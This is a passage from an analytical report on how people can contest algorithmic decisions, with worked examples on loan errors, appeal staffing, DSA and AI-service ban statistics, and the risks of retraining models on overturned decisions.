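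*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may have no evidence with which to test it, may have nowhere to take that evidence, may face reviewers with no clear standards, or may win and get no correction. People on the wider watchlist do not know the reason, and Houston's teachers had no evidence with which to test theirs. A borrower who corrects her credit report may still not get the loan decision corrected, because the bank does not have to reconsider it.

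### Which lessons carry over to learned models

Most of the older systems in the table rely on human judgment, name matching or fixed rules. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyzed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found a common view that people should contest an algorithm's decision through the same processes as a human one. That view is right about the administration around a decision, because deadlines, outside reviewers, expiry dates and a duty to pass on corrections work the same way whether a clerk or a neural network made the mistake.

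Mistakes are harder to find in a learned model than in a person's decision or a written rule. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers discovered why she was on the No Fly List by questioning an FBI agent under oath, which nobody can do with a model. In Michigan, anyone who read the rule "divide the quarter's pay by 13" could see what was wrong with it and whom else it had hurt. A learned model usually contains no such rule, so one person's successful appeal does not identify the other people it misclassified.

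An organization can rerun a case through a learned model with one fact changed, as long as it has kept the version that made the decision. In this respect, a model's decision is easier to challenge than that of an official, who would remember the first attempt when deciding the case again.

### Notice that a person can answer

A useful notice gives facts specific enough for the recipient to dispute. The government gave Jamal Tarhuni such facts but gave Saad bin Khalid few.

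For decisions by learned models, researchers have mostly worked on a different kind of notice, the counterfactual explanation, which tells people how different data would have changed the result. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of notice in *Dun & Bradstreet*. These explanations are easy to produce and understand. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) shows why they can still miss the error, using the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly.

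Suppose Aisha earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 in debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 33%. The bank's file still includes a $700 payment on a car loan she has finished paying off, so its model uses 45% and refuses her. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she can calculate her own ratio and spot the mistake. It may also be true that the model would have approved her with a down payment $30,000 larger. If the bank tells her that instead, she may spend years saving to make up for a clerk's error. Both explanations describe the model accurately, and the bank doesn't know which one would expose the mistake.

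Huang and Grote propose showing Aisha the record and asking her whether it is right, which is much simpler than giving her an explanation. That would catch the error in her record every time, and the bank could do it before deciding.

Other kinds of explanation do no better. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when an explanation conflicts with sound common sense, it shows only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case. If Aisha learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she has good reason to think the model misjudges some applicants like her. But nearly every model gets some cases wrong, and she still has no proof that this one misjudged her.

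They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead to a reversal, and Aisha's case shows how differently these work.

- **Conflicting models.** The bank could train 100 equally accurate models that differ only in details such as a random starting point. If 40 approve her and 60 refuse her, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, because at least 40 models are wrong whichever answer is right. But this reasoning assumes that the inputs are correct. Given the false 45%, all 100 models might refuse her, and their agreement would make the error look like a sound decision.
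- **Wrong inputs.** Aisha proves that her ratio is 33%, and the bank runs the model again. If it now approves her, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standard.
- **Overlooked facts.** Suppose that the 45% is correct, but Aisha has signed a contract for a job that pays twice as much and the model has no field for future income. Rerunning the model cannot help her. She needs a person with the authority to consider the contract.

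The chance to present new facts matters most when a law sets the standard and a model only approximates it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, gives the example of "medical necessity", which a patient should be able to prove with facts the software did not use. The workshop also recommended that agencies test the appeal process on realistic cases before launching a system, and that their contracts stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

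Stewart wants to give people a right to test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a copy of the model that made it, try up to 50 changed inputs and see the new scores. A result that crossed the threshold would be grounds for an appeal but would not automatically reverse the decision. Aisha would need only one test, entering 33% in place of 45%, but she would have to know that the bank had used 45%, so people need access to their records first.

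Testing is more useful against discrimination, where the record may be accurate. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a nonwhite woman, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. A thorough check therefore has to test combinations of characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 31 combinations, which fits within Stewart's 50 tests, but six can be changed in 63. Allowing more tests would let people check more combinations, but it would also make it easier to copy the model or extract other people's data from it. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

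Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms to show that evidence matters more than explanation. Among the disputes that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), and people without it succeeded in one of 11 (9%). Four people who had received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost. As Stewart acknowledges, the gap is weak proof that access to evidence caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and strong cases are more likely to win access. Stewart also coded all the cases alone and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the claim was.

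Most people will not run tests or compare models without help. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about software used to look for illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest a decision depended on officials and others who could help them. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the model and the law. Yurrita Semperena also found in an experiment that explanations and appeals made a decision process seem fairer. Perceived fairness is valuable, but an organization could achieve it with an appeal process that rarely changes a result.

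### What human review would cost

Suppose an organization makes 10 million decisions a year, 5% of them adverse. If people appeal 10% of the 500,000 adverse decisions and each appeal takes three hours to review, the reviews take 150,000 hours. A full-time reviewer who spends 1,650 hours a year on cases can handle 550 appeals, so the organization needs about 91 reviewers. If each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the total is $9.1 million, or 91 cents for each of the 10 million decisions.

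If software that drafts appeals tripled the number of appeals, the organization would need about 273 reviewers. If everyone appealed, it would need 909, at a little over $9 per decision.

Handling the appeals in order of severity requires almost no extra resources. If a tenth of the 50,000 appeals concern urgent losses, such as a home, medicine or liberty, nine of the 91 reviewers can deal with them, and the rest of the queue moves only slightly more slowly. The order should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do while the person waits. Ranking appeals by their chance of success would rely on a prediction much like the one under appeal. People also need a way to claim urgency, perhaps with a doctor's or landlord's letter, because software that sorts the queue will sometimes misclassify them too.

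Pausing a decision until someone has reviewed it protects people better than reviewing it quickly. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund although he had appealed on time, and the mistake would have cost him far less if the agency had waited. But pausing can be expensive. If each decision stops a benefit of $1,000 a month and 80% of appeals fail, every month of waiting costs $40 million in payments to people who don't qualify. That is more than four times the reviewers' yearly cost, so an agency that has to pause its decisions has a strong reason to hire enough reviewers. Without a pause, the people waiting bear the cost of the delay, and the agency saves money by being slow.

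Pausing a decision during an appeal suits benefits, accounts and ongoing treatment, where the decision would take away something the person already has. It does not help someone who was refused a loan, because there is nothing to continue, and letting a suspected hijacker fly during an appeal could be disastrous.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The staffing calculation depends on the assumption that three hours of a person's time improves the decision. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require. People defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green also worries that a human signature makes a poor system look acceptable.

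Better evidence of skill comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave call workers some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the families.

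*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reported that 90% of the bail judges studied made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

These results are fairly consistent. A reviewer with new facts, which an appeal can supply, can correct the model, but reviewing the same facts again adds little and may add mistakes. This is also why Detroit's requirement of independent evidence is more promising than its requirement of extra signatures. Reviewers should therefore read the appellant's evidence and reach a provisional view before they see the model's score. They also need to be free to disagree with the score, which UnitedHealth's staff allegedly were not.

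### AI as the first reviewer

An AI model can now read an appeal, compare it with the file and detect that a missing document has arrived. If it could safely grant 30% of the 50,000 appeals, it would save 45,000 hours of review, the work of 27 reviewers, and those appellants would have an answer within minutes.

A model that reviews appeals may repeat the original system's mistakes. Suppose the original system wrongly refuses 10% of the people who qualify, everyone wrongly refused appeals, and the reviewing model also wrongly refuses 10% of qualified people. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, only 1% of qualified people remain wrongly refused. If the models tend to make the same errors, because they learned from the same data or because the second one uses the first one's score, the figure could stay close to 10%.

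A sensible approach would let the AI grant appeals but not reject them. Any appeal it did not grant would go to a human, who would form an opinion before seeing the AI's. People might still win appeals with forged documents or text written to manipulate the AI. The organization can estimate how often this happens by having staff recheck a random sample of the appeals the AI granted. Where a wrongly granted appeal could get someone killed, as with the No Fly List, the AI should at most prepare the file for a human to decide.

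### Appeals by the million

The EU's Digital Services Act created by far the largest appeal system in this comparison. It lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, platforms now make about half of these decisions without human control. A user can complain to the platform and also go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform.

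The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which analyses the platforms' own reports, gives a reversal rate of 39% for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The two companies make different kinds of decisions, and SHEIN's rate may be high because it removes products carelessly or because sellers send in missing paperwork. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not report how they ended.

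Three-hour reviews would be impossible here, because they would have occupied about 165,000 full-time staff for those six months. Three-minute reviews would have needed about 2,700. Platforms also have to deal with groundless complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions of users for repeatedly filing them, nearly all at YouTube. Some limit is reasonable, but a platform that rejects nine in ten complaints and also decides which complainants to suspend could easily block people with valid complaints.

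In the same half-year, users took only about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Those bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they finished, far more often than the platforms' internal reviews did.

Much of that difference may come from cases that nobody examined. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

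| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reading the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reading the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms lost 88% of all these decisions, but only 59% of those in which the reviewers saw the content. Results for suspended accounts are even less informative, because the Centre accepted more than 5,000 such disputes but received what it needed to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. Its decisions took 65 days on average, a long time for someone who earns a living through the account.

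A default ruling is a strong remedy if it has consequences. A US credit bureau must delete an entry that nobody verifies, so a lender that doesn't respond loses the entry. A platform that ignores Appeals Centre Europe also loses by default, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms' final handling of a post or account matched the rulings of another body, User Rights, close to 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. User Rights staff co-wrote the article, and the organization has an interest in stronger enforcement, but bias in the reporting is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

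The same article reports that User Rights first sends the complaint to the platform and asks it to reconsider, and that 35.8% of completed cases were resolved at this stage. Organizations seem to examine a case properly when they know an outsider may read the file, so much of the benefit of independent review may come from cases the reviewer never decides.

### Banned from an AI service

AI companies also decide who may use their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many of those appeals succeed.

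| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

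Anthropic banned fewer accounts in early 2025 than in late 2024. From the second half of 2025, when it reported 1.45 million bans, to the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Detection may have become less precise, reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of accounts may have changed. Many banned accounts could belong to spammers who create them in bulk and never appeal, in which case the 3.5% appeal rate is a poor guide to how often genuine customers appeal. The totals do not separate these possibilities. Figures broken down by the reason for the ban would help, as would a random check of bans that nobody appealed.

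OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* tells users to appeal by email or through the company's support service, and promises to reverse a ban if the appeal succeeds. It says the company "may" notify people of its reasons, and gives no numbers for bans, appeals or reinstatements. Losing access to a chatbot is usually less harmful than losing a benefit, but the harm is growing as people come to depend on these tools for work.

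### Correcting more than one decision

Winning an appeal changes one decision, but the false information behind it may remain in other records. If Aisha's bank corrects only its own copy, the credit bureau that supplied the old car loan will send it to the next lender. The correction has to start with whoever first recorded the information and reach everyone who received it. The organization therefore needs a log of recipients, and each recipient should have to report what it changed. US credit law requires part of this if the consumer asks, but the watchlist's redress process does not.

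Conclusions drawn from false information also need correcting. Appeals Centre Europe advised TikTok to restore a Romanian user's post and to remove the "strike" the account had received for it. TikTok said it had followed the advice. If it had restored only the post, the strike would still have counted against the user in later decisions.

Reopening similar cases helps people who never complained. Michigan did this when it reversed 70% of the penalties that nobody had appealed. If a fixed rule or a faulty data feed caused the error, an organization can find everyone affected, rerun their cases and pay or notify them without waiting for them to submit a form. If a learned model caused it, the organization can start with people whose records resemble the successful appellant's, but it will have to check a sample of them for the same error. A set number of successful appeals with the same cause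 would be a sensible trigger for reopening cases.

Compensation is usually the last part of redress and often the weakest. Bauserman spent nearly seven years establishing that he could claim damages. A fixed payment for every reversed decision, with more for a long delay, would spare most people a lawsuit. At $500 each, 10,000 reversals would cost $5 million, enough to make an organization care about its error rate. The payments would also give the organization a reason to refuse appeals, so someone outside it should make the final decision. People with serious losses, such as those who lost a home or spent months in jail, would still need to be able to sue for the full amount.

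### Individual rights or better systems?

Scholars disagree about whether the effort should go into letting people contest decisions at all.

Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* makes the classic case for individual challenges. Programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software, in effect changing the law without a vote. Citron wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. She also argued that courts undervalue a challenge to software when they weigh its cost against the benefit to only one person, because a bug that an expert finds in one case can be fixed for everyone. In Posner's formula, "errors prevented" should therefore include all the later errors that the fix would prevent.

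Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban extended the argument to private companies in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that the affected person often knows something nobody else does, and should have a say in a decision about their own life. They respond to the complaint that this cannot work at scale by citing the large numbers of disputes companies already handle under laws on credit card billing and online copyright.

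In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues that human judgment is also biased and opaque. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that its operator has built and tested to respect due process, equality and privacy. The study of bail judges supports his argument, since most of the judges' overrides made outcomes worse. Appeals can also be unfair because they favor people with time, education and a lawyer, while a better model does not.

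*Regulating by Robot*, a 2017 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, reaches a related conclusion about the Constitution. The Mathews test for due process considers the risk of error and the cost of reducing it, so it will often favor an algorithm if the agency can show through proper testing that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than its officials did and costs less. Due process has never required perfection, and an agency that refused a more accurate system would knowingly misjudge more people.

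Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strong if the agency's comparison covers the people who receive adverse decisions, but considerably weaker if the agency reports only overall accuracy. A system that flags rare targets can be 99.9% accurate even when nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

Others would rely on independent audits of whole systems, much as regulators test medicines before patients take them. On this view, borrowers should not have to investigate a bank's model, just as patients do not have to understand a drug's chemistry. Huang and Grote consider this a serious alternative, and Grote has defended a version of it elsewhere, but they object that it gives individuals no part in decisions about themselves. Stewart adds that an audit showing that a hiring tool disadvantages a group by 3% does not allow an applicant from that group to overturn her own rejection.

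The staffing example helps show how much audits and appeals compete. If 13% of the 500,000 adverse decisions are wrong, the rate that auditors found in Medicare Advantage, 65,000 people are wrongly refused. Auditing a random 2,000 of the decisions, at three hours each, takes fewer than four reviewers and measures the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but it directly helps only the 260 or so wrongly refused people in the sample. If 80% of the 50,000 appeals succeed and each corrects a real error, appeals help 40,000 people but leave 25,000 wrong decisions standing, with no indication of how many there are.

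An organization that can afford 91 reviewers for appeals can afford four more for audits, so money is a poor reason to choose between them. It is harder to agree on what a good audit result should excuse. It could reasonably justify shorter reviews or an end to routine second opinions on the same facts, but not a refusal to look at an applicant's proof that she has paid off her car. The auditors probably never opened her file, and even a model with an excellent record will refuse her if it receives the wrong number.

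## Using appeals to improve the models

An organization that reviews thousands of appeals a year builds a collection of decisions its model got wrong. Retraining the model on them to prevent the same mistakes can make it less accurate or less fair, because the collection includes only errors that someone noticed, contested and managed to prove. As in Medicare Advantage, the success rate of appeals is also a poor guide to how often the model is wrong.

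### What an overturn rate hides

Suppose a system flags N people, and a share f of the flags are wrong. Wrongly flagged people appeal at a rate a1 and win with probability r1. Rightly flagged people appeal at a rate a0 and win with probability r0, because reviewers sometimes make mistakes. The wrongly flagged file N·f·a1 appeals and win N·f·a1·r1 of them. The rightly flagged file N·(1−f)·a0 and win N·(1−f)·a0·r0. Dividing all the wins by all the appeals cancels N:

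overturn rate = (f·a1·r1 + (1−f)·a0·r0) / (f·a1 + (1−f)·a0)

Suppose a hypothetical system flags 10,000 people, 30% of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly flagged, 15% appeal, and 70% of those appeals succeed. Of the people rightly flagged, 5% appeal, and 5% of those appeals succeed.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 450 | 350 | 800 |
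| Overturned | 315 | about 18 | about 333 |

About 42% of the appeals succeed, but they correct only 315 of the 3,000 errors. The organization sees only the last column, and very different systems would produce the same totals.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrongly flagged who appeal | Rightly flagged who appeal | Appeals | Overturned | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 3.9% | 800 | 42% | 315 of 1,000 |
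| 30% | 15% | 5% | 800 | 42% | 315 of 3,000 |
| 60% | 7.5% | 8.75% | 800 | 42% | 315 of 6,000 |

Even perfect reviewers would not narrow this range much. They would establish that 333 of the appealed flags were wrong and 467 were right, but they would not review the 9,200 flags that nobody appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 95%.

Changes in the overturn rate are just as ambiguous, and a manager could easily mistake a fall for progress when the model hasn't improved. In this example, the rate falls from 42% to 33% if the model improves and only 20% of its flags are wrong. It also falls, to 30%, if the model stays the same but correctly flagged people start to appeal twice as often, perhaps because software writes their letters.

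Experts can estimate f, the share of flags that are wrong, directly by auditing a random sample. If they re-examine 400 of the 10,000 flags, they should find about 120 wrong ones, and their estimate will usually be within about 4.5 percentage points of the true value. At three hours per case, the audit takes half as long as reviewing the 800 appeals. Halving the margin of error would require auditing 1,600 cases.

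Auditors can still misjudge randomly drawn cases. If they miss 30% of the wrong flags and reject 5% of the right ones, as the appeal reviewers do, they will report an error rate of 24.5% when the true rate is 30%. An organization can estimate how often its auditors err by giving them some cases with known answers, and then correct the reported rate.

### When only the wrongly flagged appeal

Economists have a more favorable theory of appeals. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, and that a right to appeal lets society use that knowledge. Because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases, appeals may cost less than making every first decision more carefully.

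The theory works best when appealing is worthwhile only for people with a good case. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) sets the condition that an appeal must cost less than its expected value to someone who suffered an error and more than its expected value to everyone else. Suppose a benefit of $1,000 is at stake and the chances of winning are the same as before. An appeal is worth $700 to a wrongly flagged person and $50 to a rightly flagged one. If it costs $100 in time and trouble, only the wrongly flagged will appeal. If it costs $20, both groups will appeal, but adding a $100 fee would deter the rightly flagged. If it costs $900 because people need a lawyer, nobody will appeal unless the government pays, say, $500 of it.

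In that ideal world, a0 is zero and a1 is 100%, so the number of appeals equals the number of errors and no audit is needed. In practice, people often do not know why a system flagged them, and a fee that means little to one person can stop another from appealing. Shavell's original article also considers people who are unsure whether an error occurred and people whose circumstances differ.

Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* questions Shavell's result that only people with good cases appeal. Part of the dispute is over what judges may infer from an appeal. If only wrongly judged people appealed, a judge could grant every appeal without reading it, but then everyone else would start appealing too. Shavell replies that judges would consider it improper to grant an appeal merely because someone filed it. A model follows no such convention unless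 its developers impose one. If its training data record who has appealed before, it may learn to treat an appeal as a sign of innocence, even though guilty people can appeal too.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of reversal makes adjudicators decide better in the first place, which makes some appeals unnecessary. When software makes the decisions, the threat can influence only the managers who choose the model and its threshold, and only if they face consequences for reversals.

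### Learning from one side

Organizations often have one-sided feedback: they learn the truth only about cases the system decided one way. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rates one group as risky, the bank lends to fewer people in that group, collects less evidence about them, and may repeat or worsen the mistake when it retrains the model.

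The damage can be as large as the model allows. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a very small example, restated here in terms of loans. There are two types of applicant, A and B, and all of them would repay. Nine in ten are type A. The model estimates only how much safer B is than A, and with data on everyone it would find no difference. But if it starts with a slight preference for B and the bank lends only to B, the bank sees only B applicants repay, and retraining makes the preference as strong as the model permits. The bank then turns away 90% of the applicants who would repay, and its records contain no evidence of the error.

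Appeals can help here, because they bring back some of the people the bank refused. If a reviewer reverses a refusal and the bank makes the loan, the bank also learns whether the customer repays, which is better evidence than the reviewer's opinion. But appeals are one-sided too, because a person whom a fraud system wrongly clears has no reason to complain. They therefore reveal false positives but never false negatives. In the example of 10,000 flags, all 333 corrections in the appeals file are cases in which the model was supposedly too strict. Retraining on those corrections alone would push the model toward flagging fewer people, even if it already misses too much fraud.

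### Hazards of retraining on appeals

The simplest training set would label the 333 overturned flags as wrong and the other 9,667 as right, which would mislabel 2,685 flags. Those flags were also wrong, but they were not overturned because the person never appealed or the reviewer made a mistake. More than a quarter of the examples labeled "right" would therefore train the model to repeat its errors.

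Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, studied a similar problem with office software that sorts emails or transactions and lets employees correct it. An employee who says nothing may agree with the label or may be busy. In simulations with handwritten digits, the researchers estimated how busy each user was and gave less weight to the silence of busy users, which recovered the true labels better than standard methods. Their method needs many responses from the same person. Most people who lose a benefit or a loan have only one decision to respond to, so their silence is much harder to interpret.

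People who appeal also differ from people who do not. Suppose the 10,000 flags are split equally between two groups, and 1,500 in each group are wrong. A quarter of the wrongly flagged people in the first group appeal, because they have lawyers or helpful relatives, but only 5% of those in the second group do. The first group wins about 263 corrections and the second about 53. A model trained on these corrections will treat people in the first group as safer, even though the system misjudged both groups equally often.

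A reversal may also depend on facts that are not among the model's inputs. Suppose a reviewer approves Aisha, the mortgage applicant, because of her contract for a better-paid job, and the bank adds her case to the training data. The data will show only that someone with a 45% debt-to-income ratio deserved a loan, so the retrained model may become more likely to approve applicants with the same ratio and no new job. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* notes that even an optimal classifier makes some wrong decisions because it uses only a fixed set of facts. Retraining on the same set of facts cannot remove those errors.

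*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) is one of the few studies from 2025 or 2026 that deal directly with learning from overturned decisions. It concerns an online marketplace where a first reviewer rejects a seller's appeal and a second reviewer checks the rejection. The second reviewer often reverses it after doing something the first did not, such as looking up a supplier or checking that an invoice is genuine. A language model predicting the final decision from the first reviewer's file therefore lacks the information that led to the reversal.

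The researchers used software to extract what each reviewer checked and concluded in past cases. Their system compares a new case with these records and can request a missing check instead of deciding without it.

| System | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| With explicit checks and the option to request more information | 87.5% |
| With records of past cases as well | 95.8% |
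| In live use | 96.3% |

This is encouraging, and the company did not have to retrain the language model. But the scores measure agreement with the second reviewer, so if that reviewer wrongly rejects a seller, the system is scored as correct for doing the same. Du and colleagues write that earlier work usually treated reversals as noise or reduced them to a yes-or-no label, which discards the reasons for them.

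Some people will appeal in order to mislead the model. Suppose a fraud ring files 500 appeals with forged payslips from the same fictitious employer, and reviewers wrongly accept 5% of them. The ring gets 25 false corrections, all suggesting that this employer's staff are trustworthy. That is nearly half as many as the less well-represented group won in the earlier example.

Filtering out unreliable feedback is risky, though. Lockhart and colleagues' *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) describes a classifier that scores users by how often their labels match its own, and ignores those with low scores. This can work when office staff label documents carelessly, but when people appeal against a bad model, it would ignore those the model misjudges most often. It would be safer to check the documents behind a sudden cluster of similar appeals.

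### Weights, audits and test data

Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting. A successful appeal counts as four if the person had a one in four chance of appealing, and as twenty if the chance was one in twenty. With these weights, both groups in the example above have 1,050 corrections, so the model no longer favors the group that appeals more.

Those weights require the appeal rate among wrongly flagged people, but the organization does not know who was wrongly flagged. It can see only how often each group appeals overall. If 5% of the rightly flagged people in each group appeal, the overall rates are 11% and 5%. Weights based on these overall rates give the first group about 2,390 corrections and the second 1,050, so much of the bias remains. Weighting also fails for a group in which nobody appeals, because there are no cases to weight.

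The same difficulty affects methods that try to correct for mistaken reviewers. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) tests its method on simulated feedback. It notes that real feedback arrives late and is biased toward some errors, and that nobody knows the error rate the correction requires.

A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score also never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, and weighting cannot make up for that. Valdrighi and colleagues instead have the lender set a plausible range for how likely each refused applicant was to repay, and train the model against the worst case in that range. In their lending experiments, this performed almost as well as knowing every outcome. However, the guarantee is weak if the lender knows nothing about the people it refuses, because the range is then 0% to 100%.

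Random audits avoid much of this guesswork because the organization decides each case's chance of selection. It can audit suspicious cases more often, as long as it records the probabilities. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) describes a method that uses these probabilities to correct the bias from targeted audits. If an agency audits half of its borderline flags and 2% of the rest, each audited borderline case counts as two and each of the other audited cases counts as fifty.

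Audits can also be designed to catch errors rather than measure them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares several ways to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. If the checks are accurate, checking a random 95% of decisions should leave at most about 5% wrong on average, however bad the model is. Methods that aim to check fewer cases use the model's confidence to choose them. They save effort if confidence is a good guide to error, but a model given a false debt figure may be both confident and wrong.

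An audit should cover people on both sides of the threshold, because appeals cannot reveal people the system wrongly cleared. If 2% of the claims a benefits agency pays are fraudulent, a random check of 400 paid claims should find about eight fraudulent ones. The same method is nearly useless for rare threats. In the example of a million people screened for 100 targets, the system missed one target among almost 999,000 unflagged people, and a random sample of 400 would almost certainly not include that person. Checking people who scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it cannot find targets who scored far below it.

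A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they do. Keswani and colleagues propose doing this for people about whom the lender has little evidence, while limiting the expected share of borrowers who default. On two standard datasets, their method found more of the qualified people in every group but slightly reduced overall performance. An earlier approach approved everyone at the start, which few banks would tolerate. Neither approach is acceptable in airline security screening, where one wrong approval could let a hijacker board.

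Whatever data an organization trains on, it should hold back some randomly chosen cases to test the result. *SemTree* (2026) describes a system that decides cases by asking a language model a series of questions. After the researchers added questions designed to fix its errors, the system corrected 975 test decisions but got 701 wrong that it had previously gotten right, a net gain of only 274. A team that tested the new version only on successful appeals would have seen the corrections but not the new errors. The test cases also need reliable answers, and the organization has to replace them from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a model to the same test will eventually overestimate how good it is.

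### Repairs that need no retraining

Many successful appeals require a simpler fix than a new model, such as deleting a paid-off debt from a lender's file or adding birth dates to a name match. These repairs are easy to make and test, and they do not alter decisions about unrelated people. But organizations do not always make them. The watchlist's rate of wrong matches hardly changed in about 15 years, although the Center had a record of every encounter.

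Changing the threshold is a larger step because it trades one kind of error for another. Suppose an audit finds that 60% of the 2,000 lowest-scoring flags are wrong, compared with 22.5% of the other 8,000. Raising the threshold to drop those 2,000 would spare 1,200 people a wrong flag, nearly four times as many as the appeals helped. It would also let 800 rightly flagged people through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system is for. An airport might reject the change, while a benefits agency might accept it if each missed case costs a few hundred dollars.

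Some language-model systems consult past decisions each time they make a new one, so a wrong decision can lead to more wrong decisions without any retraining. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports a test of a refund request under a policy based on Airbnb's. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts. It never approved the request when researchers showed it three similar but weaker ones labeled as denied, but approved it every time when they labeled the same three as approved.

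When the cases had no labels, the model also approved the request every time it appeared next to the weaker cases and never when it appeared next to stronger ones, apparently because it was comparing their merits. This result comes from only one request, but it suggests that a company should correct the recorded outcome as soon as an appeal succeeds. Otherwise, the overturned denial may count against the next customer.

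### Two agencies that reviewed their own decisions

The best evidence on whether organizations learn from appeals comes from human judges rather than models. The US Social Security Administration runs the disability program that stopped George Eldridge's payments. A claimant who loses before one of its administrative law judges can ask its Appeals Council for a review, and the Council can send the case back. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that the most common reasons for sending cases back stayed much the same for years, so returning individual cases was not teaching the judges to avoid those errors.

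In 2008, the Council began recording the errors in a structured form. Its staff had mapped the agency's rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, and reviewers answered questions about whether a judge had followed the right path. By 2012, the Council had identified 170 types of error. It developed training on particular errors and sent it to the judges who made them. When nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear, a problem that training individual judges would not fix.

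The Council also began randomly reviewing decisions that nobody had appealed, about 3,500 to 7,100 a year. Most were awards of benefits, which claimants have little reason to challenge, so the reviews could reveal errors that appeals would miss. By 2015 the Council had not started random reviews of unappealed denials, so it still did not know how many disabled people who didn't appeal had been wrongly denied benefits.

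| | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
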